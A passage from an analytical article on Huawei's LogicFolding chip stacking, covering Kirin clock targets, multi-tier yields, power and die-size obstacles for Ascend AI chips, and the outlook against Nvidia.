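| Kirin 2026 | 3.1 GHz | 323 picoseconds | Testing (on sale since September) |
| Kirin 2027 | 3.39 GHz | 295 picoseconds | Testing |
| Kirin 2028 | 3.71 GHz | 270 picoseconds | Final design checks |
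| Kirin 2029 | 4.0 GHz | 250 picoseconds | Final design checks |

The 2027 target is the most credible because Huawei already has test chips, and TechSoda reports that laboratory samples have reached 3.39 GHz. Those samples don't show how many production chips will run that fast, or at what voltage.

Shorter wires probably can't deliver the whole increase. In the example critical path from earlier, the flip-flops, gates and clock allowance take 284 picoseconds, so the path couldn't run faster than 3.52 GHz even if the long wire and the crossing took no time. The 2027 target would leave 11 picoseconds for the wire and the crossing, and the path couldn't meet the later targets without other changes.

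Those numbers are invented, but any path with gates has such a limit. To reach 4 GHz, Huawei would need faster transistors, a higher voltage or fewer gates between flip-flops. SMIC's next process, N+4, could make the transistors faster. Putting fewer gates between flip-flops means dividing the work into more steps, and a processor with more steps loses more time whenever it has to discard work and start again.

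### Three tiers and more

He Tingbo expects LogicFolding to develop over the next decade from selected paths to whole chips on three, four or more tiers. She gives no date for the third tier. In October, Xu said Huawei would explore multi-layer folding after the next chip, so it would face two known difficulties one at a time, first a finer bonding pitch and then more tiers.

The effect on yield depends on how Huawei uses the extra tiers. Adding a third tier of the present size would cut the share of working stacks from 61% to 46%, and adding a fourth would cut it to 35%. Dividing the present 241 square millimetres of silicon among three smaller tiers would keep the yield near 60%. Both approaches raise density per unit of footprint, but the second needs hardly any more silicon per working chip than the present design. For phones, shrinking the chip is therefore the cheaper way to use a third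 tier, provided that the additional TSVs don't take up too much room.

Adding more tiers also depends on bonding at lower temperatures and ending the TSVs at the sixth metal layer, both planned manufacturing changes. In a chip with fourteen metal layers, like the Kirin 9030 Pro, today's TSVs would reach the thirteenth, so ending them at the sixth would keep them out of seven layers. This matters most in a middle tier, which needs more TSVs.

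The export controls affect this stage more than the first chip. Epoch AI points out that uncontrolled machines are enough for the two-tier process, while the controlled ones matter for raising yields and moving to three or more tiers. The clearest example is filling TSVs with copper, since a third tier would need many more TSVs.

### Why AI chips come later

Huawei's Ascend processors for AI data centres will not use LogicFolding for several more generations. In the meantime, He Tingbo plans to rely on chiplets, 2.5D packaging and stacking with solder bumps or hybrid bonds of ordinary pitch. The Ascend 960, 970 and 980 should follow the present 950 at yearly intervals, and the Ascend 990 would be the first to use LogicFolding, around 2030.

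Die size is one reason for the delay. Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre phone chip work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. Before any bonding faults, about half of the two-tier stacks made from phone dies would work, compared with about 1% of those made from AI dies. Two wafers would provide roughly 225 working phone chips or one working AI chip.

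The 1% is a worst case in which every defect is fatal. AI processors consist largely of identical cores, and manufacturers routinely sell processors with a few cores switched off. Suppose 100 cores cover 80% of the large stack, and Huawei can sell it with up to ten disabled. On average, about three cores would have a defect, so nearly all the failures would come from the remaining 20% of the area, which all the cores share. The yield would rise to about 43%, or to 32% after bonding losses at the particle density assumed earlier.

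Huawei can also use smaller dies. The Ascend 950 has two computing dies of about 400 square millimetres, while the previous 910C had two of about 665. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the change to improve yield. Huawei could fold small chiplets and place several side by side, but the connections between them would be slower.

Outside forecasts about large chips have been too pessimistic before. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre processors. Epoch AI now identifies N+3 as the process used to make the Ascend 950, which Huawei is producing in the hundreds of thousands. This volume doesn't mean that N+3's yields are good, because Huawei has few alternatives and may accept costs that other companies wouldn't.

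Power is the other obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that a phone chip uses perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend uses hundreds. At 0.9 volts, 10 watts requires 11 amperes, or 0.09 amperes per square millimetre of the Kirin. A folded AI chip of 800 square millimetres that uses 400 watts at 0.8 volts would need 500 amperes, or about 0.63 amperes per square millimetre.

That is nearly seven times as much current per unit of area. TSVs and their keep-out zones already occupy about 8% of the Kirin's lower die. If Huawei added TSVs in proportion to the current, they would take up more than half of the AI chip's lower tier. To avoid that, each TSV would have to carry much more current, or Huawei would need another way to deliver power.

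Phones are a sensible place to learn because Huawei sells tens of millions of them, which gives its suppliers plenty of practice before they bond larger dies. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) reports that other Chinese companies are also gaining experience with AI packaging. Most packaging work, however, is much coarser than LogicFolding.

### Area, perimeter and 3D Folding

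He Tingbo's case for stacking AI chips rests mainly on geometry. In a 2.5D package, memory and connections to other chips surround the computing die, so their signals have to cross its edge. A square die with side N has computing capacity proportional to its area, N², but its edge is only 4N long. A die 10 millimetres wide has 2.5 square millimetres of circuits for every millimetre of edge, while one 20 millimetres wide has 5. The larger die therefore needs twice as much data through each millimetre of edge to keep its circuits busy.

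Epoch AI notes that LogicFolding alone makes the imbalance worse. A second tier of logic in the same footprint can double the computing capacity without lengthening the chip's edge.

Huawei's answer is "3D Folding", a broader plan that moves memory, power and outside connections from the edges of the chip to its surfaces. Memory would bond directly to the logic. Power would enter from the back of the silicon, with voltage regulators built into the stack. Optical modules beside the processor would carry data to other chips, at 8 terabits per second each. He Tingbo argues that these resources could keep pace with computing, since surface area also grows with N².

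According to LiveNews.co.nz, data can move between the two tiers of Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip at 125 terabytes per second, or about 1 terabyte per second for each square millimetre of bonded surface. This must be a theoretical maximum, because moving that much data would take 10 watts even at 10 femtojoules per bit. The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 950 AI processor with the fastest memory, reads that memory at 4 terabytes per second, which a few square millimetres of bonds could in principle match.

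He Tingbo's geometric argument is sound but less decisive than she suggests. Dies can't keep growing, because lithography machines can't print one larger than about 850 square millimetres. Manufacturers increase computing capacity by adding more dies to the package, and each new die adds its own edges. They also keep sending more data across each edge. Epoch AI reports that memory bandwidth rises from 8 terabytes per second in Nvidia's Blackwell processors to 22 in their successor, Rubin, and both use memory beside the die.

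He Tingbo also writes that every ampere of current has to cross the edge. In most modern packages, though, power enters the die through solder bumps across its underside, so this connection already grows with the die's area. The bottleneck is further out, where current from regulators around the chip flows sideways through the board and package.

Stacking memory on logic creates a new heat problem. DRAM stores bits as small charges that leak faster at higher temperatures, so it has to refresh them more often. Placing it directly against a processor that uses hundreds of watts may require better cooling or a slower processor.

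He Tingbo projects that "hardware integration" will grow more than a hundredfold between 2026 and 2035, or about 67% a year, mainly through 3D Folding after 2030. She doesn't define hardware integration, so nobody can check whether Huawei is on course.

### Will it close the gap with Nvidia?

Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. LogicFolding can't do much to narrow that gap, because it arrives at the end of the period. In 2028, an Ascend made on SMIC's N+4 would have about 137 million transistors per square millimetre on the Bohr metric, roughly a quarter of the density expected of Nvidia's stacked Feynman processor.

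In the near term, folding also wouldn't relieve Huawei's more pressing shortage, high-bandwidth memory, because it adds transistors to the computing die without increasing the memory supply. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese manufacturers can supply to Huawei.

Epoch AI expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory widens from 2.7 to 9 times. Chips with more computing power would then help Huawei more, so introducing LogicFolding around 2030 fits this forecast.

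Folding Ascend chips would also increase demand for wafers, because each chip needs two tiers of silicon. Epoch AI warns that pairing more computing power with each gigabyte of memory could make SMIC's wafer output the next bottleneck. Huawei's AI plan for the 2030s therefore depends on SMIC expanding its capacity as well as on better bonding.
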